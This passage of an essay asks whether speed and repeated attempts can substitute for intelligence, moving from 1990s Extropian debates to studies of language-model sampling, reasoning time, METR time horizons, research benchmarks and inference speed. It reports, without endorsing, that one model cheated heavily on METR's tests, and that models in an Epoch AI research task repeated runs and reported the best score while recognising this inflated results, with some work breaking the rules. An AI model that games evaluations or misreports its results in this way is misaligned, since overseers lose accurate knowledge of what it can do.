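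Bostrom objected that an infinitely fast computer might be logically impossible, since it could tell whether any program ever stops, which Turing had proved no ordinary computer can do. It would run the program for a second, and if the program hadn't stopped by then, it never would. Finney answered that he had imagined the machine only to ask how hard the method would be to find if speed were no obstacle.

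Bostrom also noticed that his proposal to have a computer search through millions of candidate programs requires a test for intelligence that the computer can apply by itself. He pointed out that a fixed IQ test would not work, because the search would find a program that answered those particular questions and could do nothing else. Somebody has to write a better test, however fast the computer is.

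Several subscribers considered simulating evolution, since it had produced intelligence without an IQ test. According to the subscriber John Clark, Eric Drexler had calculated that simulating every brain since the Cambrian explosion 570 million years ago would take 10^38 instructions, which a nanotechnology computer the size of a large factory could execute in about two years. Finney replied that brains become intelligent because of the problems animals face in their surroundings. Frogs, for example, need tongues and flies to catch before they can evolve brains that predict where a fly will go. He thought that simulating bodies and surroundings as well might multiply the work by 10,000 or 100,000, which would increase the time from two years to at least 20,000 years.

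Bostrom thought a rough simulation of the environment might take much less computation, but he doubted that evolution would reliably produce intelligence again. He estimated that there are about 10^18 habitable planets, but people know of intelligent life on only one, and nobody knows how much luck it took to evolve there.

Even at Drexler's lower figure of 10^38 operations, finding the program takes vastly more computation than running it. By Moravec's estimate of the brain, that many operations could run one human-level mind for 3 × 10^16 years, about two million times the age of the universe. Language models have since shown that the search can be done with far less computation, and that Bostrom was right to expect much from a simple learning rule and a lot of hardware. Training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took about 4 × 10^25 operations, less than a trillionth of Drexler's figure.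 But the model learned from human writing, so human brains had already done much of the computation that the search would otherwise have needed.

### What a thousandfold speed-up buys

In September 1999 another subscriber, Emlyn O'Regan, wrote that fast enough hardware should be equivalent to a "qualitative leap in intelligence", and offered a factor of 1,000 as "an absolute guess" at how much speed would be enough. He was discussing machines that had already reached human level, and found it hard to imagine that making a more intelligent one would then be prohibitively difficult.

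A simple model shows when he could be right. Suppose that a field has 1,000 known facts, and that an insight consists of seeing that a few of them belong together. A thinker with no sense of which facts are promising has to try every combination, at one a second:

| Facts in the insight | Combinations | Normal speed | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 6 days | 8 minutes | half a second |
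| 3 | 1.7 × 10^8 | 5 years | 2 days | 3 minutes |
| 5 | 8.3 × 10^12 | 260,000 years | 260 years | 3 months |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^15 years | 8 × 10^12 years | 8 billion years |

A thousandfold speed-up cuts the time needed to find an insight that depends on three facts from five years to two days, which onlookers might well mistake for a leap in quality. An insight that depends on five facts would still take 260 years. A thinker who could tell at once which 20 facts mattered would find the five-fact insight in about four hours at normal speed, and a ten-fact one in two days. For the ten-fact insight, that ability saves far more time than a millionfold gain in speed would.

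The model understates what the fast thinker could do because it leaves out signs of partial success. If each correct fact made the rest of the puzzle a little clearer, the thinker could add facts one at a time. Finding ten would then take at most about 10,000 tries, or less than three hours at normal speed. How much speed can achieve therefore depends heavily on whether a problem gives any sign of partial success. Einstein spent about eight years on general relativity, with partial successes and wrong turns, so his search was not blind, but he also had to recognise which results were worth pursuing.

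The thinker in the model can also hold all the facts in mind at once. In the 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues, Sullivan called paper an important "cognitive enhancement" because it stores ideas outside the brain and leaves more of the brain free for creativity and criticism. But he suspected that even with plenty of paper, a human might not have the attention span to keep track of a modern processor's design. Notes are useful only when someone reads them back into memory, so a person who can think about just two pages at a time may never notice what 50 pages have in common.

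### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation, rejects the idea that a machine could have thoughts forever beyond human reach. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) starts from the principle, shared with Bostrom's poodle example, that all thinking is computation and any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. Deutsch concludes that human brains can think anything an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can, limited only by speed and memory. He argues that technology can equalise both, since whatever speeds up machine thought can speed up human thought too.

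This argument alone would apply to poodles too, but Deutsch also believes that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that all thinkers create explanations in the same way, by guessing and then criticising their guesses. A person who wanted to understand a superintelligence's theory could look for a better explanation, or learn a better way of looking, instead of working through its computations step by step like the dogs. Each success would make the next search shorter.

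The online discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes at length a further argument from Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replied that if brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If brains lack something that no such aid could supply, part of the world is inexplicable, and he considers that claim no better than belief in the supernatural.

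This dilemma leaves out the possibility that part of the world has a good explanation that some minds can grasp and humans cannot. Such an explanation would be no more supernatural than quantum theory, which chimpanzees cannot grasp. Deutsch can rule this out only if, as he claims, humans have already made the jump to being universal explainers. But in the same book he only "tentatively" assumes that abilities such as consciousness and general explanation arrive together in a single jump, and he allows that there could be levels in between.

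If Deutsch is right, Vinge's dog would never reach a human insight by its own thinking, because it has not made the jump. Finney's average person could discover general relativity, though perhaps only after a very long time. But on Deutsch's account of prehistory, time alone would not be enough. He believes that people had brains capable of creative thought for hundreds of thousands of years and invented almost nothing, because their cultures taught them to dread new ideas. A sped-up mind with the same dread would presumably get through those years faster without inventing any more.

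He also describes the search for understanding as far too large for anyone to try every idea. He credits every improvement in computer chess since Turing's first program design in 1948 to better ways of confining the search to promising moves, which is an overstatement, since faster hardware also helped. Still, better search methods mean that two minds with equal speed and memory can differ enormously in what they achieve. Deutsch can reply that a person is free to learn the better method, but his opponents doubt that everyone can learn it.

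### The immortal mouse

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) discusses a fictional version of Deutsch's position, from Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002). In the novel, a "General Intelligence Theorem" holds that any mind at human level can think about anything thinkable. Egan's future has human-level minds running on fast computers but no superintelligences, because minds cannot become any more general.

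Yudkowsky pointed out that many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, and that some probably never could. If one of them were immortal and never got bored, that person could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape, but would still not understand linear algebra, because nothing in their own brain would represent it in a usable way. Yudkowsky added that an immortal mouse could run the same simulation, so we learn very little about a mind from its ability to do so. The important ability is forming suitable ideas of its own. Humans can form some that chimpanzees cannot, such as the number thirty-seven.

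He thought that a truly general mind could quickly come up with suitable ideas for almost any solvable problem, a standard humans fall short of. He conceded that every future technology people can imagine seems to be within human understanding. But he considered this weak evidence that greater powers of abstraction would be useless, because people could not list technologies they are unable to imagine.

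Yudkowsky's linear algebra example also has a weakness. People who fail to learn the subject have usually had only a few months of classes, so their failure doesn't show that they couldn't learn it with a thousand years of patient teaching. Sullivan and Musick would expect most of them to succeed with that much teaching. Yudkowsky said only that some people "probably" cannot learn it, which is the kind of claim that Finney's Mensa test might have checked.

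In the online discussion of Deutsch, one participant also objected that a truly universal machine has unlimited memory and can run any program, whereas nobody can wipe a human brain and load a new program. Another replied that people can make as much memory as they need. That reply addresses the shortage of storage but not any fixed habits of thought that evolution built into the brain.

A third participant imagined teaching the rules of Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false, to his kindergarten self. The child could have learned every operation, but he would not have known what they were for or been able to work out a rule he had forgotten. The example can support either side, because the child did grow up to understand such things. Deutsch would attribute this to learning, while his opponents could attribute it partly to a maturing brain.

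Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) argues that a complete physical simulation does not amount to understanding. Almost anything can serve as a vehicle, and no list of arrangements of atoms covers every possible game, because a game is defined by its purpose. By this reasoning, a computer could calculate the path of every atom in a football match without representing that anyone was playing. A faster computer would finish the calculation sooner but would still lack the idea of a game.

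### The premises that decide it

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Deutsch disagree even though they all accept that one universal computer can imitate another. The most important question is whether a mind can use its extra time to acquire better ways of thinking. Vinge doubted that uploads could do this if they gained only speed. He wrote in 1998 that they would not become much greater "within themselves", and that even if immortal they would stay within "the compass of the original blueprint". In his 1993 essay, he predicted that a mind of fixed capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years; if so, extra speed would only make the repetition start sooner.

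History offers some evidence that humans with more time to think can reach new insights instead of repeating old ideas. In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky argues that the differences between the eleventh and twenty-first centuries come mostly from time, with at most a small contribution from genetic change. Much the same kind of brain that once had no algebra beyond simple equations later produced general relativity. But that progress came from billions of people, some of them geniuses, with fresh minds in each generation, so it does not show that one average person would have got as far alone in the same time.

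If a mind can improve its own methods, whether speed can make up for lower ability depends on the problem and on the mind's working memory. Speed is a good substitute for ability when the thinker can tell that it is getting closer to a solution and can split the problem into parts small enough to hold in mind, and a poor one when it can do neither.

A program that can rewrite its own code, like Yudkowsky's seed AI, could use its extra time to change its own design, for example by enlarging its working memory. O'Regan's guess is therefore more plausible for such a program than for a human who only thinks faster, as long as the program can find those improvements with the abilities it already has.

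## What AI systems gain from more time and more attempts

The Extropians had only thought experiments about fast dogs and immortal students, but language models have made part of their dispute testable. Researchers can leave a model's parameters unchanged, let it think longer or try a problem thousands of times, and count how many more problems it solves. To compare the results with human ability, they also need a scale, and two widely used scales count hours of human work.

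### Measuring machines in human hours

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed replacing the single threshold of human-level AI with a scale. He defined a *t*-AGI as a system that outperforms most human experts on most intellectual tasks when each expert has time *t* to finish the task. A one-second AGI would have to outperform them at recognising objects in pictures or judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and a one-month AGI at projects such as founding a company.

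Ngo limits the experts' time but not the machine's. He left out how much computation the machine uses because he expected that the difficulty would usually be getting a machine to do a task at all, and that a system able to do it would rarely need more than a tiny share of the world's computers. His *t* therefore measures capability, even though its unit is time.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, turned a similar idea into a measurement in March 2025. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to carry out a set of tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, *t*. AI agents (models with tools for running code and using a computer) then try each task six times. METR fits a falling curve to the results, which one can write as

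probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often take it for the time an agent can work alone. It also reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

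METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, their horizon was up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that a computer can check.

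These figures depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its pool of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. They also depend on how METR treats cheating. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, Buntz (2026) reports that the model cheated so often in a test that METR would not endorse any single estimate. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success.

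Agents do worse on ordinary work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents in October completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A curve like METR's, fitted to these two points, suggests that agents succeed 50% of the time on tasks of about two hours, far below METR's 27, and 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam similarly put the task length for 80% success at 16 minutes at OpenAI, after some adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. He calculated that estimates from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times too long, respectively.

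Part of this gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on people who are new to each project. Naam notes that a specialist might work up to ten times faster. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most research lacks. In the November update, METR included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

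Neither scale shows what happens when an agent tries again. METR's results for GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, give one clue. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. But a model that fails a task six times in a row might still succeed if given ten thousand attempts.

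### Ten thousand attempts

If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | more than 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
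| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Enough attempts can make up for a model's weakness on a problem only if the model can solve it at least occasionally. The same distinction separated Sandberg's uploaded dog from a mind that is only slow.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at math and programming problems and measured "coverage", the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in published software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result until then was 43%.

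Weaker models gained even more in proportion. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. With the same increase in attempts, Pythia-160M, an even smaller model, went from 0.27% to 57% on competition mathematics, though some of that must be luck because many of the answers are small whole numbers. None of the Pythia models solved any of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts, and guessing is very unlikely to work on those. Brown and colleagues suspected that the Pythia models had been trained on too little code.

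Over much of the range, each tenfold increase in attempts raised coverage by a similar amount. That is much slower than the formula predicts for a single problem, where the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). A benchmark mixes problems of very different difficulty for the model. Ten attempts solve most problems with a 10% chance of success per attempt, a hundred solve most of those with a 1% chance, and so on. Coverage keeps rising slowly as long as some remaining problems have an even smaller chance. It stops rising when only problems with zero chance remain, but nobody can identify those from a finite number of failures.

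### Why a cheap checker matters

In measuring coverage, a problem counts as solved if at least one of the 10,000 attempts is correct. Someone still has to identify a correct attempt before the answer can be used.

With a reliable checker, the average cost of one correct solution is

(cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / *p*

Suppose that a weak model charges $1 an attempt and succeeds 1% of the time, and an able one charges $100 and succeeds half the time. An automatic test costs one cent, while an engineer who needs an hour to check each attempt costs $150:

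| | Weak model | Able model |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | $101 | $200 |
| Engineer | $15,100 | $500 |

When the automatic test checks the answers, a hundred attempts by the weak model cost half as much as two by the able one. When the engineer checks them, the hundred attempts cost thirty times as much as the two, because almost all the money pays for reading wrong answers. In a real case like the top row, Brown and colleagues found that five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed more software faults than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of the time, for less than a third of the price.

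Tests can check a program, and a proof assistant can check every line of a formal proof. Most questions have no such checker, so researchers have looked for substitutes. One is majority voting, which accepts the answer that the model gives most often. If the right answer appears in 5% of attempts and a particular wrong one in 20%, more attempts make the vote more likely to choose wrongly. Another substitute is a "reward model", a second model that scores answers, but it also makes mistakes. With 10,000 attempts, a small Llama 3 model gave at least one correct answer to more than 95% of the competition mathematics problems, but neither method picked the right answer for much more than 40% of them. Both methods stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

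A checker can also be good but imperfect. If it accepts every right answer and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

If a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, a model that succeeds on 1% of attempts gives accepted answers that are right half the time. For a model that succeeds on 0.01% of attempts, only one accepted answer in a hundred is right. More attempts produce more accepted answers but do not change the share that are right. Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this argument in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024). They tested it by taking programs that had passed a benchmark's standard tests and running them through stricter ones. Weaker models had produced more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the stricter ones. Some weak models therefore could not match a single attempt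 by a strong model, however many attempts they made.

### Thinking longer about one answer

When a model makes ten thousand separate attempts at a problem, it can't use what it finds in one attempt to improve another. It can instead spend the same computation on one long line of thought, in which it can notice and correct mistakes.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Charlie Snell, Jaehoon Lee and colleagues compared revising an answer with making separate attempts, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 on competition mathematics problems. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them. On easy problems, the model did best by repeatedly revising its answer, presumably because its first attempt was usually on the right track. Harder problems called for a mixture of revisions and fresh starts. By choosing the method to suit the difficulty,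 they needed about a quarter of the computation to match the usual approach of taking the best of many separate attempts.

They then asked whether a developer should spend extra computation on thinking time or on a larger model. On easy and medium problems, the small model with more time could beat a model about 14 times its size, with the same total computation for training and running. This advantage was strongest when the model had relatively few questions to answer, because extra thinking uses more computation on every question, while a larger model only has to be trained once. On the hardest problems, the larger model did better, and extra time helped the small one very little.

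In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, one of the first "reasoning models", which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement, compares it with the company's earlier GPT-4o on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students. With one attempt at each problem, GPT-4o solved 12% and o1 solved 74%. Choosing the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring method to choose from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The 62-point gain from teaching the model to use its thinking time was more than three times the 19-point gain from making 1,000 attempts instead of one.

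More thinking time eventually stops helping. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff, Zitong Yang and colleagues made a reasoning model continue whenever it tried to finish by adding "Wait" to its chain of thought. Its score on the AIME rose from 50% to 57%, then levelled off after about six additions. Adding "Wait" too many times could send the model into repetitive loops. Vinge had expected a mind of fixed capacity to become similarly repetitive after a few thousand years.

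Extra time can even make answers worse. Aryo Gema, Alexander Hägele and colleagues describe several cases in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). One kind of question gives the model an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probabilities, and asks how many fruits it has. The longer Claude models thought, the more likely they were to answer wrongly, because they tried to use the probabilities. OpenAI's reasoning models were better at ignoring such distractions, but tended to apply memorised solutions to problems that only looked familiar. Gema and colleagues designed these questions to cause errors, so the results don't show how often extra thinking makes answers worse.

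### Whether training adds ability or saves attempts

The improvement from GPT-4o to o1 looks like a gain in capability, but it might also be closer to a gain in speed if GPT-4o could have found the same solutions with many more attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), by Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen and colleagues, compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions that had also been trained with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems with checkable answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. With one attempt per problem, the reinforcement-trained versions did much better. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them.

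Suppose, for example, that a base model solves problem A on 60% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Reinforcement learning strengthens the approach that works for A, so the trained model always solves A but never B. With one attempt at each problem, the average score rises from 31% to 50%. With 200 attempts at each, the base model has a 98% chance of solving B as well, while the trained model still solves only A. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models, and that training had made it more likely to appear but somewhat less varied.

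The base models might have reached some right answers through bad reasoning, for example by guessing a small whole number. Yue and colleagues checked a sample of solutions to the hardest problems by hand and found valid reasoning for most of those problems. Xumeng Wen and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), had another model check the reasoning and counted only solutions that passed. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on some mathematics tests at every number of attempts they tried.

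Longer training also changed the result. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. On tasks the base model already did well, training mostly made it more consistent, as Yue and colleagues had found.

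A short course of reinforcement learning therefore mainly reduces the number of attempts a model needs, which matters a lot when each attempt is expensive or nobody can check 200 answers. A long course can also let the model find solutions that repeated attempts had not found. No experiment can rule out that the base model would have found them in a billion attempts, but a model that needs that many is no more useful in practice than one that never succeeds.

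### Research with a longer budget

In November 2024 METR published RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on research work that takes hours, rather than on exam problems that take minutes. It has seven tasks in machine-learning engineering, such as making a piece of code run faster on a graphics chip or training a better model with limited resources. Hjalmar Wijk, Tao Lin and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts and ran agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview on the same tasks with the same computers.

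| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the humans |
| 8 hours | The humans scored slightly higher |
| 32 hours | The humans scored twice as high |

The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the human experts. In two hours, an agent had tried several ideas, while many of the experts had barely become familiar with the problem. But the agents did not build well on what they had learned, because they held on to wrong assumptions and often failed to react to surprising results. The Claude agent did best when Wijk and colleagues split its time into half-hour runs, started each one afresh and kept the highest score. Its 32-hour score was therefore the best of 64 short attempts, while the human score for 32 hours was the best of four eight-hour attempts.

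Repeated attempts should have helped AI agents on RE-Bench, since most of its tasks let them easily measure their own scores. The agents of 2024 still fell behind human experts, who gained more from each additional hour. The point at which experts overtake agents has since moved much later. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had found that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans they had tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

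Hours are an awkward unit for comparing agents with engineers, because an hour of each costs a different amount. METR (July 2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which humans begin to achieve more per dollar than an agent. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR very roughly estimates that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500.

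The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models did when each could spend up to $10,000 a run on improving a record from March 2026. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The human contestants had also spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so their advantage at larger budgets must have come from choosing or developing their ideas better.

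The speedrun gives contestants a number to improve. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more open-ended task that Epoch AI set in October 2026. Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model, and gave each model 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time. It compared their inventions with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it, and neither model had internet access.

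GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Epoch AI reduced the figure to 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and leaving out the parts that broke the rules. The method seemed to be a copy of older ones. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models spent some of their budget repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best result. If a useless method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. Repetition therefore raises the reported score without improving the method, and the models' reasoning showed that they recognised this. Owen and Bye conclude that a human would have to check all such research carefully, which puts it in the expensive row of the table for checkers.

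Epoch AI also tried newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, but neither it nor Claude Fable 5.1 matched the original. The models therefore also had difficulty carrying out a known idea, and better ideas alone would not have been enough to match SDPO. The test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that models have improved very quickly and would have scored far lower a year earlier.

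*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, reports similar results from two case studies. In each, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Only an expert can check this kind of work well, and an expert can read a few attempts but not ten thousand.

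### The slow machine as an expensive one

None of these agents is slow in elapsed time. In 2000, Linksvayer imagined a machine as able as a person but much slower. Its nearest real counterparts are reasoning systems that need an enormous amount of computation to do what a person does quickly. Their owners can spread that computation over many chips and so pay more instead of waiting longer.

An early version of o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, is the clearest case. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that most people find easy and earlier models had found very hard. François Chollet, who created the puzzles, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that o3 solved 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. In the 1,024-attempt test, it wrote about 57 million tokens per puzzle. A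 person thinking at 13 tokens a second, the pace assumed earlier for counting digital workers, would need 51 days to think that much, while the computers took about 14 minutes.

The foundation later put the cost at about $4,500 a puzzle. Chollet estimated that a person would do the same work for about $5. o3 therefore cost about 900 times as much as a person, a ratio close to the slowdown at which Brown had said even a research tool would stop being useful.

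Brown had advised anyone with such a machine to wait for better hardware. In December 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 90.5% of the puzzles at $11.64 each, about 1/390 of the cost a year earlier. Hardware that doubles in speed every 18 months would have taken 13 years to reduce the cost that much, so most of the saving must have come from models that needed less thinking to reach the answer, as in Yudkowsky's 1998 example of the crude seed AI that rewrites itself to be more efficient.

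The cost per puzzle fell for a fixed set of puzzles, but the tasks that frontier agents can complete get longer every few months, and Ord has asked whether the cost of doing them rises faster than their length. If agents can complete tasks three times as long each year and the cost also triples, their cost relative to human labour stays the same. If costs rise more quickly, the growth in time horizons comes partly from heavier spending, and the most advanced agents become less competitive with people. An agent could then be capable of a month-long task but too expensive for anyone to use for it.

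Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a human would cost, and argues that this percentage has not risen as the tasks have become longer. If 3% is the price of one attempt, a success costs 6% of the human cost on average, since half the attempts fail. The buyer must also pay to check an average of two attempts for each success. Checking adds almost nothing to the cost of a program with good tests, but if an expert needs a day to assess a research result, the checking could easily cost more than the machine's work.

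## One fast mind or many copies

With language models, the number of copies and their speed cannot be traded off as freely as in the formula *n* × *s* = *H* / *R*, which divides the available computing power between them. Running more copies is cheap, but running each copy faster is expensive, and beyond a certain point existing chips cannot provide more speed at any price.

### What limits a language model's speed

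Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* explains that a language model processes all its input tokens in parallel but generates its output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. A chain of thought is output, so the model can think only as fast as it can generate tokens.

*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) breaks down the time a language model takes to generate each token. In the simplest kind of model, the chips must read every parameter from memory for each token. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, or 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's H100 chip reads at most 3.3 terabytes a second, so one chip would need 42 milliseconds to read the whole model, but only about 0.14 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token.

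The chip can use the waiting time to serve other people. It can apply each parameter it reads to about 300 separate conversations before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. In this simple model, 300 copies run as fast as one and cost no more in total. Real systems share less perfectly, partly because each conversation has its own stored context to read. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost by a factor of 2.6, compared with a factor of six for perfect sharing.

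To make one copy faster, engineers divide the parameters among several chips, so that each chip has less to read. But the chips have to combine their results about four times in each of the model's 80 layers, and they cannot continue until the messages arrive. Erdil's simplified formula gives these times for each token of Llama 3 70B:

| Number of chips | Reading memory | Exchanging messages | Tokens per second |
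|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

With more than 26 chips, the model gets slower, because the extra messages add more time than the extra chips save. The formula leaves out several practical delays, but in 2024 the fastest provider using Nvidia chips served this model at about 150 tokens a second, within a factor of two of the formula's maximum.

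Enlarging a model usually makes it more capable, but it also reduces the model's serial speed. By Erdil's rule of thumb, the time to generate each token grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model a hundred times larger runs at a tenth of the speed.

Speculative decoding recovers some of the speed. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, since it can process tokens that are already written in parallel. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects. The method is exact, so the answers are as good as if the large model had written every token itself. Erdil calculates that Llama 3.1 405B runs about twice as fast for a similar cost if it accepts 80% of the drafted tokens. The Taalas chip has its model's parameters built in, so it does not have to fetch them, and it runs about 18 times as fast as Erdil's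 maximum for a model of the same size on H100s.

The speed at which ordinary chips run a single copy of a model has grown much more slowly than Moore's law would suggest. Erdil compared three generations of Nvidia chips and found that each one raised a model's speed by about 25% at a fixed cost per token, while halving the number of chips required. The generations came out a little over two years apart, so speed at a fixed cost would take about seven years to double, compared with the eighteen months Bostrom assumed in 1998. For language models, most of the gain from better chips has gone into running more copies.

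### Speeds in 2026

Customers can buy speed without buying extra capability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 generates 52.8 tokens a second, according to the newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anthropic sells a "fast mode" that runs the same model up to 2.5 times as fast, with no change to its intelligence or capabilities. OpenAI offers up to 2.5 times the normal speed for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its *Fast mode for API Customers*.

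The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected figures for human speeds in *What will GPT 2030 look like* (2023). At his conversion rate of four tokens to three words, Claude Opus 5 writes about 2,400 words a minute, or 5,900 in fast mode:

| Human activity | Words per minute | Opus 5 compared with a human | Opus 5 in fast mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 160 | 15 times as fast | 37 times |
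| Reading | 300 | 8 times | 20 times |
| Thinking, in the fragments that come to mind | 380 | 6 times | 16 times |
| Thinking, with the fragments expanded into sentences | 4,200 | 0.6 times | 1.4 times |

Steinhardt took the speed of human thought to be 380 words a minute. By that measure, GPT-4 ran at about human speed in April 2023, and he expected models to be about five times as fast as humans in 2030. Claude Opus 5 passed that speed four years earlier than he expected.

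The last two rows describe the same human thoughts but differ by a factor of 11, depending on whether one counts the words that occur to a person or the sentences they stand for, so such comparisons settle little. Steinhardt adds that a model is writing as well as thinking, sometimes in code that a person would produce much more slowly, but that models also get less done with each word. The early version of o3 that wrote 57 million tokens about a single grid puzzle is an extreme case. Timing people and models on the same task avoids the problem. METR's agents were typically several times faster than humans on tasks the agents completed, a much smaller lead than a comparison with speaking speed would suggest.

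### The price of speed

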